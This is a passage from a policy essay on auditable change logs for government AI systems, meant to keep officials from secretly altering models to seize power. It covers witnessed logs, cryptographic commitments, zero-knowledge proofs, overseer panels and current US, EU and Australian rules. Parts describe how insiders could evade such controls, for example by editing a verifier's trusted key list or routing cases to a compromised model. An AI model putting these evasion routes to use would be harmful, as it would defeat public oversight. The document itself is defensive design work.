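
### Who would refuse on the public's behalf

In Private Cloud Compute, which has hundreds of millions of users according to Dittmar and colleagues, each person's phone does the checking. A government AI system has no comparable group of users, but each institution that uses its answers or supplies its data could first demand proof that changes to the system were logged.

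| Who checks | What it could withhold | Who might overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own case software | The cases | The agency's administrators |
| Keepers of other registers, such as police files | The data | The ministry in charge of the register |
| The treasury's payment system | The money | The finance minister |
| The vendor that holds the key to the weights | The ability to run the model | The government that regulates the vendor |
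| Courts | Legal force for the decision | A leader who appoints loyal judges |
| Software used by citizens and their advisers | Voluntary compliance | The makers of that software |

The check is weakest in the agency's own software, because the people who would bypass the log probably administer that software too. The treasury's payment system is a better place for it. In the benefits example, the screener sends approved applications there for payment. If the payment system accepted only batches signed by an attested and logged screener, an administrator who altered the screener without logging the change would stop payments across the country, and someone would ask why within a day.

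Citizens come closest to the position of Apple's users. An audit letter could carry a printed code containing the server's signature, the fingerprint of its configuration and the proof. A tax adviser's software could scan the code and report whether the witnesses had seen the configuration that chose the return for audit. This check would come only after the system had chosen the return, but nobody in the tax agency could control every adviser's computer. The check would be stronger if a law voided decisions made by an unlogged configuration, because each recipient of a letter would then have a reason to run it.

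The vendor could block unlogged changes before the system runs by supplying the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to a machine whose attestation matched the log. Splitting the key among several institutions would keep any one of them from releasing it alone. This stops working once somebody has an unencrypted copy, and a usurper could always install a different model that needs no key. But that model would have no access to police files, payments or weapons until the systems that control them had accepted it. The most important refusals are therefore those of the institutions that hold the data, the money and the equipment.

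Policing and military work are a harder case, because the AI system may act directly instead of producing a decision that someone has to accept. Each robot or drone could check its own updates and reject new instructions that lack a witnessed proof. This would work offline, because the countersignatures arrive with the update. However, an offline device could not check for later log entries, so it might still accept an old but genuine configuration.

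### Emergency overrides

Engineers normally keep emergency access, called break-glass access, for when a system breaks. Apple considers this access exceptionally difficult to limit while somebody is using it. An engineer backing up a server during an outage might accidentally copy personal data, and ransomware gangs look for break-glass credentials because of what they unlock. Apple therefore left this access out of its servers. They have no debugging tools and no remote shell, the usual means of typing commands into a distant machine. Only logs and measurements in formats fixed beforehand can leave them.

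A phone user can wait for an email summary, but a benefits agency cannot wait to fix a screener that wrongly rejects every applicant on the Friday before a public holiday. The problem is worse if several witnesses are offline. The agency can prepare for most such failures without an override. Stopping the system should never require a proof, since staff can then handle urgent cases by hand. The agency can also log a simple fallback configuration in advance, have the witnesses sign it, and switch to it at any time. If callers accept only the latest entry, they need a standing exception for this fallback, which the log should list by name.

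That leaves the rare fault that needs a new configuration when fewer than seven witnesses can sign. The callers could then accept fewer signatures, say three of the nine, on an entry that is marked as an emergency and expires after 24 hours. They would refuse an emergency entry that changed the administrators, the keys or the log's own settings, or that switched off a filter. The callers would enforce this exception as part of their rule, so the operator's staff would not get to decide what counts as an emergency.

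A time limit on emergency changes would be a poor safeguard by itself. Grok gave its strange answers for only a few hours, and a plotter may need only one night. A leader could also declare a new emergency whenever the last one expired. Callers should therefore accept one emergency entry and, after it expires, only the fallback until the full panel has signed again.

Armed forces would have the strongest claim to a wider override, because an enemy might deliberately cut them off from their witnesses. But they also operate the systems a plotter would most like to redirect. If a country gives its commanders a general wartime override, the log will restrain them least when they are most powerful.

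### Control of the verifier

Every check described above depends on a short list that the checking program trusts: the chip maker's public key, the log's public key, the witnesses' keys, and the number of witnesses required. Whoever can edit that list can make any configuration pass. For instance, an administrator could add the key of a second log and record the hidden changes there. The original log would stay intact, the attestations would be genuine, and the program would report no problems.

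Apple fills nearly all of these roles itself. It makes the chips, signs the server software, publishes the log, and writes the program on the phone that compares them. If Apple wanted to cheat, or a government forced it to, it could send phones an update that skipped the comparison. The safeguard is that the update would run on devices that other people own and can inspect. Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the program that does the checking, and Apple has published some of its source code. In a ministry, by contrast, the staff might be the only people able to inspect the computers that run the checking program.

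The body that maintains the verifier should be separate from the one that runs the AI system, and preferably answer to a different authority, such as the audit office or the courts. Updates to the verifier and its list of trusted keys should go through the same log and take effect only after some weeks, so that readers can object to a new key before any caller relies on it. Outsiders also need a copy of the verifier to test. Beshane's prototype applies a related rule on a small scale. It does not accept a key just because it arrived with a signature, and an auditor has to obtain the key by another route.

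The chip maker's key is the hardest to guard, since whoever holds it can certify a fake chip and sign a false report of what a machine is running. A government may be able to compel a domestic manufacturer to misuse its key, and a foreign manufacturer is subject to another government. Trust in hardware vendors is also a concern outside government. In June 2026, a developer asked on Apple's forum whether Apple's privacy guarantees still held across every hardware vendor, in a post titled *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*. An agency that accepts reports from either of two manufacturers is only as safe as the weaker one. It could instead run the same configuration on both kinds of chip and require their reports to match. This would roughly double the hardware cost, but an attacker would have to compromise both manufacturers.

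## Logging changes to classified systems

The tax agency could publish most of its log without harming anyone, but an air force could not publish a prompt listing the radar signals a model should treat as hostile, because an enemy would change its signals. Forethought expects governments to use their strongest models where they alone hold power, in military operations, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement. Someone trying to seize power would want those systems most, and oversight of them is already weak, partly because much of the work is secret.

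Witnesses can countersign checkpoints of a classified log because they do not need to read its entries. The problem is how to let anyone else check the log when the state will not disclose its contents.

### Commitments

A commitment is a published hash that fixes a secret record now so that people can check it later. Suppose an intelligence service uses a model to search intercepted messages, and a filter keeps journalists' messages out of the results. When an administrator switches the filter off, the logging software takes these steps:

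1. It writes the record, "Journalist filter: off".
2. It draws a fresh random value of 256 bits.
3. It joins the record to the random value, hashes the two together and publishes the result in the log.
4. It stores the record and the random value in secret.
5. On the release date, the service publishes both. Anyone can then hash them and compare the result with the log.

The service cannot later claim that the record said "on", because it would need another random value that produced the same hash with the new wording, and nobody knows how to find one.

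Without the random value, a foreign spy could work out the record in under a minute by hashing its two likely wordings, "Journalist filter: on" and "Journalist filter: off", and seeing which result was in the log. A longer record would not be much safer. If outsiders knew that the service has 40 AI systems, eight kinds of change and 300 administrators, and that each entry gives the minute of the day, there would be about 138 million possible records, which an ordinary computer could hash within minutes. Similarly, if the service adopted a model that anyone can download, a rival could hash the popular models and recognise the one in the log. The random value prevents these attacks because an attacker would have to guess it as well as the record, and it has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

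If the service loses the random value, it can never open the commitment, so somebody else must also hold a copy. The service should also commit to each field of an entry separately, so that it can release the date and the approver's name while keeping the text of the prompt secret. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for tracing goods through supply chains, allows this kind of selective disclosure, so a company could reveal when it shipped something without revealing how much.

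### Proofs about records nobody can see

A reader cannot tell from an unopened commitment whether the change inside followed the rules. A zero-knowledge proof can convince the reader that it did without revealing anything else about the change.

A witness in the CoSi scheme countersigns by proving to readers that it knows its secret key *x* without revealing the key. It answers an unpredictable challenge *c* with *v* − *c*·*x*, where *v* is a random number that it never reveals. Because *v* is random and secret, readers learn nothing about *x* from the reply.

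Other proof systems can handle longer statements. The prover first writes the rule as a program that answers yes or no, and then proves that it knows secret inputs for which the program answers yes. To show that two authorised officials signed a change, the public inputs would be the commitment and a list of the keys that may approve changes. The secret inputs would be the record, its random value and the two signatures. The program would check three things:

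- the record and the random value hash to the published commitment
- both signatures are valid for that record
- the signatures come from two different keys on the list

The public would learn that two authorised keys had signed, but not whose they were or what the change was. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) defines a building block for this, a proof that one commitment contains a message and another contains a valid signature on it. It also describes how to prove that a certificate log left out a certificate it had promised to include, without revealing which one.

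Auditors could use such proofs widely. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) suggests using them to check that a company has paid the right tax without seeing all its accounts. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) analyses a scheme in which an authority commits to a secret rule and later proves that a particular decision followed from it. A newspaper or an oversight body could check the proof. This might work for a secret routing rule, but proving the same about an answer from a model with billions of weights would take far more computing.

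A proof covers only what the program checks, so two officials could still have signed an unlawful order, or one person could hold both keys. The proof also doesn't show that the record matches the system in use. To confirm that, the programs that call the system still have to check its attestation, which they can do inside the classified network.

### Sealed court orders on a public ledger

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, combined these tools to oversee secret surveillance. American courts can order technology companies to hand over a user's data. They often seal the order so that the suspect does not learn of it, and forbid the company to discuss it. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but judges forget to lift them, and the public cannot request documents it does not know exist. Secrecy also helps hide abuse. In 2016 the authorities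 arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor for using forged judges' signatures to spy on a love interest for about a year.

In the proposed system, everyone involved posts to a public append-only ledger. The judge posts a commitment to each order and at least the date when its seal expires. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a proof that the request matches an order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. A forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge, so the prosecutor could not have produced the proof.

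Frankle and colleagues implemented three kinds of proof. One shows that whoever posted a commitment knows its contents. Another shows that two commitments have the same contents, which can confirm, for instance, that the agency requested the email address the judge approved. The third shows that a commitment matches one of up to 1,000 others without revealing which, so that nobody can link a request to a particular judge.

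Each proof was 287 bytes long. Creating one took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes on a 16-core computer. Checking the simpler kinds took a few milliseconds, and checking a match hidden among 1,000 commitments took about a third of a second. The files needed to create proofs took up hundreds of megabytes, but only the party creating the proofs has to store them. These time and storage requirements would be negligible for an agency that makes a few changes a week.

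Courts could also use the ledger to publish combined statistics without disclosing their individual figures. A judge who had issued seven orders would split that figure into 12 random-looking numbers that add up to seven, and send one to each of 12 appeal courts. Each appeal court would add up the numbers it received, and the 12 subtotals would sum to the national total. Nobody could learn an individual judge's figure unless all 12 appeal courts colluded. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeal courts' part took less than 20 seconds, but counting how many judges had exceeded a limit was much slower. Military commands could use the same method to publish the total number of times they had switched off a filter that year without any command revealing its own figure.

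One of the design's assumptions suits courts better than a government that might turn on its own constitution. The proof system needs a one-time setup with secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues would have several reputable institutions do the setup together, since the setup is secure if at least one of them is honest. They name the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, ideally with bodies from other branches of government. For a log of changes to military AI, the participants should include an opposition party or a foreign university, which would not need to see classified information. Bulletproofs, another proof system, needs no secret setup, but its proofs are larger or slower to check.

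The other assumption concerns the commitments. Frankle and colleagues used the hash method described above, but they also discuss Pedersen commitments, which hide a record even from an opponent with unlimited computing power. They think this might reassure national security officials. But a Pedersen commitment binds its maker less firmly, and a government with a large enough quantum computer could open an old one as a different record, so a log meant to restrain its operator should probably use hashes.

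Frankle and colleagues concede that no technology can force people to post, or to post the truth. An agency and a company that collude could post nothing, or a consistent set of false entries. As a safeguard, they suggest that a judge check the ledger when the data is used as evidence at trial. That would rarely help with military or intelligence systems, whose work seldom reaches an open court. Frankle and colleagues still believe their approach could extend to the FISA court, which has complained that it cannot independently check whether agencies obey its orders. A year earlier, Goldwasser and Park, who also worked on the 2018 system, had proposed similar proofs for laws whose text is itself secret in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*.

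In their 2019 paper *SAMPL*, Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues objected that agencies and companies might forget to post, and that a company might be afraid to report an agency's misconduct. The Justice Department's inspector general had found that company employees gave the FBI phone records after only a verbal or emailed request. SAMPL therefore routes every request and reply through an independent "enforcer", who compares the accounts and dates with the judge's order and blocks anything that goes beyond it. The enforcer does not learn the suspect's name and cannot read the emails. In tests on four desktop computers, the cryptographic checks on 50 days of email from 30 people took just under ten seconds.

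An enforcer is much like the programs that refuse unlogged changes to an AI system, because a separate party can stop the action before it happens. But SAMPL assumes that the enforcer is honest and that the agency and the company never deal with each other directly. Panwar and colleagues suggest that inspectors general act as enforcers.

### Three levels of access

*Seldom* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2024) describes a way to release secret records in stages. It proposes an anonymity network similar to Tor, except that the police can ask a consortium of independent bodies to reveal who is behind suspicious traffic. The consortium records each request on a "translucent ledger". The public learns immediately that somebody made a request and whether the consortium approved it. The computer operators who must act on an approved request receive a Merkle proof that reveals only the part they need.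 After a fixed delay, everyone can read the request, the reasons and the votes, but the suspect's identity never goes on the ledger.

A government could handle changes to classified AI systems in a similar way.

| Who | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | A commitment to each entry, its release date, the proof that two officials signed, and the witnesses' countersignatures | At once |
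| Cleared overseers outside the chain of command | The full entry and its random value | At once, before the change takes effect |
| Everyone | The full entry, apart from any field that a law protects for longer | After a fixed delay, perhaps five years |

The public commitments also protect the overseers. An overseer can hash each entry she receives and compare the result with the public log, so the agency cannot show her a harmless entry and file a different one. She can also detect when an entry has been withheld. If the public log contains 412 entries and she has received 411, she can announce which number is missing without disclosing any secret.

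An overseer is not allowed to describe an entry in public, so it is harder for her to object to one she has read. *ECO/CPO-DAG* includes a possible remedy, a proof that two sealed records together break a rule. She could prove that an emergency change stayed in force for longer than 24 hours without identifying the system. The government might still call this a leak, so the law would have to establish in advance that it is not.

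The final release should not depend on the agency, which could destroy its own copy. In Seldom, every consortium member holds the ledger, so one honest member can ensure that it is released on time, and only a unanimous vote can postpone the release. If the ledger contained state secrets, any one member could also leak them all early. A government would probably prefer to encrypt the entries and split the key among five bodies, any three of which could open them together. Three dishonest bodies could then publish the secrets too soon or withhold them forever.

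### What the pattern of entries gives away

The number and timing of log entries can reveal sensitive information even if the entries are unreadable. A rival that saw thirty changes to a navy's targeting systems in one night would expect trouble the next day. Similarly, Frankle and colleagues worry that a gang in an area with little crime might change its habits on learning that the local judge had approved surveillance. To hide which judge signed, judges could use a group signature, which shows only that the signer belongs to a group, such as the judges of one region.

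To hide the timing of changes, the log could publish on a fixed schedule. For example, it could add eight commitments every ten minutes and fill any unused places with commitments to blank records. Outsiders could not tell which were blank, and the 1,152 commitments a day would take up less than 40 kilobytes. The agency would have to open every commitment for the overseers, since an administrator could otherwise hide a change in a place marked as blank. A change would normally wait at most ten minutes before taking effect.

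Seldom uses sham entries for a different purpose, to check that the network's computers respond honestly. Testers send fake requests, which Wagner and colleagues expect to outnumber the real ones. The testers later announce which requests were fake, so the public still knows how many were real.

A government that hid the number of changes from its enemies would also hide it from its citizens. Outsiders would then lose one of the few warnings they could get from a secret log, which is a sudden burst of changes. Publishing totals after a delay, computed the way the courts would compute theirs, would restore some of that warning. Frankle and colleagues warn against publishing such totals too often, because people could match them to particular events.

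### Release years later

If log entries open after five years, their release will come too late to stop an overnight coup. Only the cleared overseers could notice what had changed while the coup was under way. If it succeeded, its leaders would have no reason to open the old entries, though the public could at least see that they were overdue. Panwar and colleagues want civil liberties groups to watch for sealed orders that have expired and ask judges to open them. Journalists could similarly track overdue log entries for AI systems.

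The disclosure delay can vary from change to change. The text of a targeting prompt might have to stay secret for ten years, but the agency could probably disclose within a week, without naming the system, that somebody had created a new administrator, cut the number of required approvals or switched off a filter. Separate commitments for each field make this possible, but the law would have to set the delays beforehand, because the agency will nearly always ask for the longest one.

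### Dismissing the overseers

On 24 January 2025, days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. CJME, a Canadian radio station, reported that each received the same two-sentence email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason, and that the dismissals covered all but two of the cabinet agencies with an inspector general. Trump gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the specific reasons for each removal that the law required.

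Eight of the fired inspectors general sued, including the Defense Department's. CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* reports that Judge Ana Reyes found in September that the president had obviously broken the law. She declined to reinstate them, reasoning that he could give the proper notice and remove them again after 30 days. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as writing that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm". She was weighing the harm to the plaintiffs. If they had been the only readers of a secret log, 30 days could have been long enough for a usurper to finish seizing power. The president had by then nominated successors at five of the eight agencies, so a leader in his position could also choose the log's next readers.

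Nothing suggests that these dismissals were related to AI, but they show that a legal protection may not delay a dismissal by even a day and that publicity may not reverse it. Anyone who gives inspectors general the role that Panwar and colleagues proposed should assume that a president can remove them overnight.

The overseers should therefore owe their posts to different people. A panel of five might consist of an inspector general, the legislature's audit office, a group of judges, and one legislator each from the governing party and the largest opposition party. All five would receive each entry at the same moment, and the AI system would load the change only after three of them had acknowledged it. An acknowledgement would mean that the entry had arrived and matched its commitment, not that the overseer approved of it, so a computer could send it at any hour. If a president dismissed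 the inspector general, the other four overseers would still receive entries, and each would have a full copy of the log. If the president removed three of the five, the system would stop accepting changes.

He would then have a pretext to demand an emergency exemption, as he would if the witnesses stopped signing. He could also leave the overseers in office but withdraw their staff's security clearances, which the executive usually controls. To strengthen the legislature, Forethought proposes giving the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security. It also proposes letting whistleblowers in secret agencies take their concerns to Congress.

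Even a well-designed panel would be easier to capture than the witnesses. A state can ask foreign institutions to countersign its hashes, but it will not let them read its secrets, so every overseer who can read the entries is within the leader's reach. If he captured all five panel members, the foreign witnesses would still have proof of the log's size and root, but they could not tell anyone what had changed.

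## What governments record and disclose about AI changes now

Several governments require someone to record or report some changes to their AI systems, but none is known to have outsiders countersign a log of those changes. The requirements come from rules on procurement, computer security and product safety, which probably weren't written with a coup in mind.

### What vendors must tell American agencies

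The most detailed rule is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the American government's buying. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), gave a vendor seven days to report any change to its service that materially increased bias in the output or weakened the guardrails. The notice had to describe the change and its purpose, how the vendor had evaluated it, and any new limitations. Such a notice is similar to the benefits agency's log entry in the earlier example, but without hashes or a signed approval.

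The vendor also had to give 30 days' notice before changing which AI systems it used for the contract or bringing in another company to provide one. It had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency try a replacement model before the old one became unavailable, for 30 days if the replacement was a major version and 15 if it was a minor one.

The seven days started when the vendor identified the effect of a change, so a vendor that never tested for bias would have had nothing to report.

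The March draft also required any system that reasoned in steps or searched documents to summarise those steps, link to the sources it used, and state why one model was chosen over another. Stating the reason for the choice of model would help against the routing attack described earlier, in which an administrator sends one district's cases to a compromised model. Vendors also had to log and justify each time a person looked at the government's data, and let the government see that log.

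But another term would have weakened a safeguard by requiring that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, although vendors did not have to retrain a model to comply. Anthropic's rule that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately is arguably such a policy. A government that enforced this term would be asking vendors to remove refusals that might stop a usurper.

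GSA published a second draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August, according to its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) notes that GSA was still deciding whether to issue the clause directly or go through formal rulemaking. The June draft also had 30-day and seven-day notices. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents could have applied even when an incident did not involve government data (Mondaq, 2026).

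GSA issued the final text on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October.

| What happens | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor adds or replaces a model | 30 days' notice before a planned change to the AI systems it has disclosed | 30 calendar days' written notice in advance |
| The model's provider retires it | Reasonable effort to let the agency try the successor first | Notice within 5 business days of the provider's announcement |
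| Guardrails weaken, bias grows or performance falls | Within 7 days of identifying it | Within 7 calendar days |
| Vendor materially breaks the clause | No separate deadline | Within 72 hours of actually knowing |
| Security incident | Within 72 hours of discovery | Within 72 hours of discovery, if it may affect government data |

Most of the final deadlines come from Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), which also says that emergency changes have their own rules. The seven-day deadline comes from Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

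Suppose the benefits agency buys its screener from a vendor that plans to replace the underlying model on 1 March. The vendor must write to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, by 30 January. If the vendor instead keeps the model and loosens a filter on 1 March, the officer may not hear of it until 8 March, unless the loosening also counts as a "Material Change" that needs advance notice. Someone plotting to seize power would often prefer to loosen a filter. A week's delay is reasonable for reporting that a chatbot has become less accurate, but far too long for detecting a seizure of power.

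### What the final clause does with logs

The final clause keeps a weaker version of the tracing terms. Vendors must provide "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. If the system reasons, retrieves documents or acts as an agent, the vendor must provide a summary of the system's recorded steps, partly through an "administrative audit trail" that other software can read. Vendors do not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that contractors must also set up audit logging.

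Despite its name, the administrative audit trail seems to log how the system is used. It would show that the screener looked up an applicant's tax record and then referred her to an investigator, but not necessarily that somebody had rewritten the prompt the day before. It also covers only the steps that the system records, which the vendor largely chooses.

It is also unclear who controls these logs. The March draft counted metadata and logs as government data, which the government would own. Mondaq notes that the final clause leaves them out of the system's "data outputs". The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes a new term, "government usage context", for records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works. A log of an agency's prompt changes would probably fit that description. An agency that wants to be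 sure of getting such a log should name it in the contract.

At the end of a contract, the vendor must permanently delete the government's data and anything it built specially for the government, including fine-tuned weights, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. This protects privacy but would also destroy evidence. If an official had a model fine-tuned to favour one party's supporters, letting the contract lapse would be enough to have it deleted, and an outsider with the model's hash would have no model to test. Legal 500 advises vendors to settle conflicts with record-keeping rules in advance, and an agency with a change log could arrange then to keep every version it has logged.

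The final clause also extends less far up the supply chain than the June draft. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, described duties that would have applied to the whole chain, including developers with no government contract. Under the final text, a vendor passes the duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Will quotes an Nvidia executive who argued for this during the consultation: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

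That principle protects data well enough, but a secret loyalty would enter a model through the people who train it. A developer could train a compromised model and give the finished weights to a hosting company without ever seeing a government record, and none of the duties would pass to the developer. The main contractor remains responsible for meeting the clause, but it may know no more about the training than the agency does.

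Two terms give the government some ability to catch and stop a bad change. It may run its own automated tests on the system, so an agency could run the repeated tests described earlier. Under the March draft, the agency could keep its test questions secret from the vendor. The government may also suspend use at any time, whereas the June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem.

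### How far the clause reaches

The clause covers purchases through GSA in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into or comes out of the model. It does not cover a contractor's own office tools. GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November, and contracting officers can choose to add it to older contracts.

The armed forces often buy AI outside GSA contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed agreements directly with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Such agreements can include similar notices, but the GSA clause does not require them.

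GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a standing departure from its own purchasing regulation that it can adopt without the usual public process. Will explains that a deviation is in effect policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule, and that GSA promised a comment period for the formal rule. Until GSA issues that rule, an administration that did not want the notices could withdraw them by memo. GSA also said that it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the changes, so readers have to compare the drafts themselves.

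Outsiders learn little from any of this. The vendor writes to a contracting officer, who works for the executive branch. A journalist could ask for the notice under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act lets agencies withhold companies' confidential business information. (The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 concerns the companies' own controls.)

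Cloud providers have parallel duties under FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal use. Under rules FedRAMP published in 2025, providers don't have to give notice of routine changes. They must report "adaptive" changes, which are modest improvements, within ten business days of finishing them. For "transformative" changes, they must send initial plans 30 business days before the change and final plans ten business days before it, then report within five business days of finishing. The notices go to FedRAMP and the agencies that use the service.

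This is more orderly than the GSA clause, and providers must record how they judged each change. But the provider decides a change's type. A dishonest engineer could call a new model "routine" and send no notice, and customers would have no reason to expect one.

### What agencies must record about their own changes

Vendors send all of these notices to the government. When J. Marsh of the benefits agency adds a sentence to the screener's prompt, the vendor has no change of its own to report. The vendor may also be barred from disclosing the change. The March draft listed system prompts among the government's data, and the final clause requires vendors to protect government data from unauthorised disclosure. A vendor's engineer who found the tax agency's sentence about one party's donors would probably break the contract by sending it to a newspaper.

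General computer security rules cover the changes an agency makes itself. The main ones are in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of controls from the standards agency NIST. Federal agencies must apply stricter sets of these controls to systems that could cause more harm.

For systems of moderate or high impact, the agency must decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change before approving it, and record the decision and what it then did. It must also record when accounts are created or altered and when administrator powers are used. These records cover most of the events a log of administrative changes would need. The weakness is that the agency chooses which changes to control. An agency that lists software updates but leaves out prompts has followed the rule, and Marsh's edit then needs no review. In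 August 2025, NIST began work on versions of these controls for AI.

Under SP 800-53, every federal system must also protect its audit records from unauthorised change and deletion. High-impact systems must keep copies on a separate machine and protect them cryptographically, for instance with signed hashes. These measures would stop the lone administrator who deletes entry 6, but not an agency head, because the agency controls the signing keys and both machines. The catalogue includes two-person rules for making changes and for deleting logs, but none of the standard sets of controls requires either.

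The White House budget office, OMB, issued a logging memo, M-21-31, in August 2021, after Russian hackers used compromised SolarWinds software to spend months inside federal networks. Agencies must keep most logs in searchable storage for 12 months and in slower storage for another 18. They must also hash the logs, periodically check them against the hashes, and give them to the FBI or the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, on request.

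A copy at CISA would be harder for an agency insider to alter, although CISA answers to the same president. The memo predates the wide use of chatbots and lists no category for prompts or model weights. An ordinary log might show that Marsh's account wrote to a configuration database at 16:42 without recording the text it wrote. After 30 months the agency may discard even that record, so a reader could not trace a gradual loosening over a whole presidential term.

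Agencies were slow to comply with M-21-31. The Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that only three of 23 large agencies had reached the memo's top logging level by the August deadline. Since agencies struggled to keep ordinary security logs, they would need time, money and some pressure to keep a better log for AI.

Outsiders can check compliance only indirectly. Inspectors general evaluate each agency's security programme once a year, and the public can read some of the results. An evaluation might reveal that an agency does not review prompt changes, but it would rarely identify a specific important change.

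### Public lists of AI uses

A 2022 law and later OMB memos require U.S. agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish theirs. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies. Each entry includes details such as the system's purpose and stage of deployment.

The inventories help outsiders because people can't request the change log of a system they don't know about. A reader could learn that the benefits agency screens applications with a model, but not that the agency changed the model's prompt in May. If the agency changed the prompt back before the next inventory, the entry might read the same in both years. An annual inventory could still support a log if each entry gave the address of the system's log and its latest root hash. This would take almost no work and would make it obvious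 which systems had no log.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. These include screening applications for public benefits, but probably not choosing tax returns to audit, because the Act's introductory text says that tax authorities' administrative work should not count as law enforcement. The Act would therefore cover Marsh's edit to the benefits screener but might not cover the donors sentence in the tax agency's prompt.

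The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, partly so that investigators can spot a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A system changed in this way needs a fresh assessment before further use. The builder and the agency that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The builder must also keep technical documents, including a description of the changes it has made, for ten years.

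Unlike the GSA clause, the Act covers changes that a government makes itself. An agency that substantially modifies a system it bought takes on the builder's legal duties. If Marsh's sentence counted as a substantial modification, the benefits agency would have to assess the screener again and document the change. But the agency would decide whether it counted, and for benefits systems it would also do the assessment itself. Nobody outside the agency would automatically receive notice of the edit.

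Under the EU AI Act, regulators can demand the logs if they give reasons. The builder must report a serious incident, which includes a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days of learning of it. An official who hid a change is unlikely to report a resulting incident, so the duty mostly helps when somebody else discovers the harm. The Act does not require tamper-evident logs or copies held elsewhere.

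The Act also creates an EU-wide database of high-risk systems. A public authority must register there before it starts using one. Anyone can search the entries, except those for policing, migration and biometric identification, which only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. This resembles the split between the public and cleared overseers proposed above for classified systems, with two differences. The public sees no commitment to the restricted entries, so it cannot tell whether one has disappeared. Also, an entry describes the system and its use and summarizes its likely effect on people's rights, but does not track each new version of the prompt.

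The Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. According to its introductory text, a military system falls under the Act once somebody uses it for civilian or law enforcement purposes. On paper, then, an army that used its targeting software on protesters would have to give the regulator logs and documents, but the government would presumably claim the exemption by calling the protests a matter of national security.

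Most of these duties have not started, so nobody can yet say how well the logs or the database work in practice. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. The duties for uses such as benefits and policing now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The Act as first passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply.

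### Australia's archived statements

Under a policy that took effect in September 2024, Australian government agencies must publish a statement explaining why they use AI, where the public may deal with it directly, and how they monitor it. They must review the statement at least once a year and whenever their approach changes significantly. The policy does not cover the Defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies.

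When an agency rewrites a statement on its web page, later readers see only the new wording. An Australian National University tracker archives the statements every day, so outsiders have an independent copy of the old wording. If a page said in March that staff make every final decision, and in June that they review "selected" decisions, anyone could compare the two copies and ask what happened in between.

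This is the only arrangement described here in which somebody outside government holds the earlier versions. It needs no law or cooperation from the agencies, and a university in almost any country with similar statements could copy it. The university could easily strengthen it by publishing a daily hash of the archive, so that an agency could not credibly accuse it of altering the old copies.

However, the archive records what agencies say about their AI, and an agency might be running something different. The benefits agency could add Marsh's sentence to its prompt without changing its statement, which would still be true in general terms. When xAI published Grok's prompts by hand, outsiders reading the public version could miss an instruction that the company never posted. The Australian statements reveal even less about the running system because they do not include prompts.

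### How the regimes compare

An agency could assemble a fair part of a change log by combining the notice contents from GSA's March draft, the approval record from SP 800-53 and the outside copy from the Australian tracker. No regime yet requires all three, and the regimes that protect their records most strongly tend to publish the least.

| Regime | Would tampering show? | Outside witnesses | What the public sees | Does it cover the government's own administrators? |
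|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | No such requirement for the notices | None | Nothing by default | No, only vendors' changes |
| FedRAMP change notices | No such requirement for the notices | None; customer agencies receive copies | Nothing by default | No, only cloud providers' changes |
| SP 800-53 | Yes for high-impact systems, unless the agency itself rewrites the log | None | Summaries of annual evaluations | Yes, for the changes the agency chooses to control |
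| OMB M-21-31 | Yes, unless the agency itself rewrites the log | None; CISA and the FBI can ask for logs | Nothing by default | Yes, but mainly as account activity |
| US AI inventories | No | None | A yearly list of uses, without defence or intelligence | No, changes are not listed |
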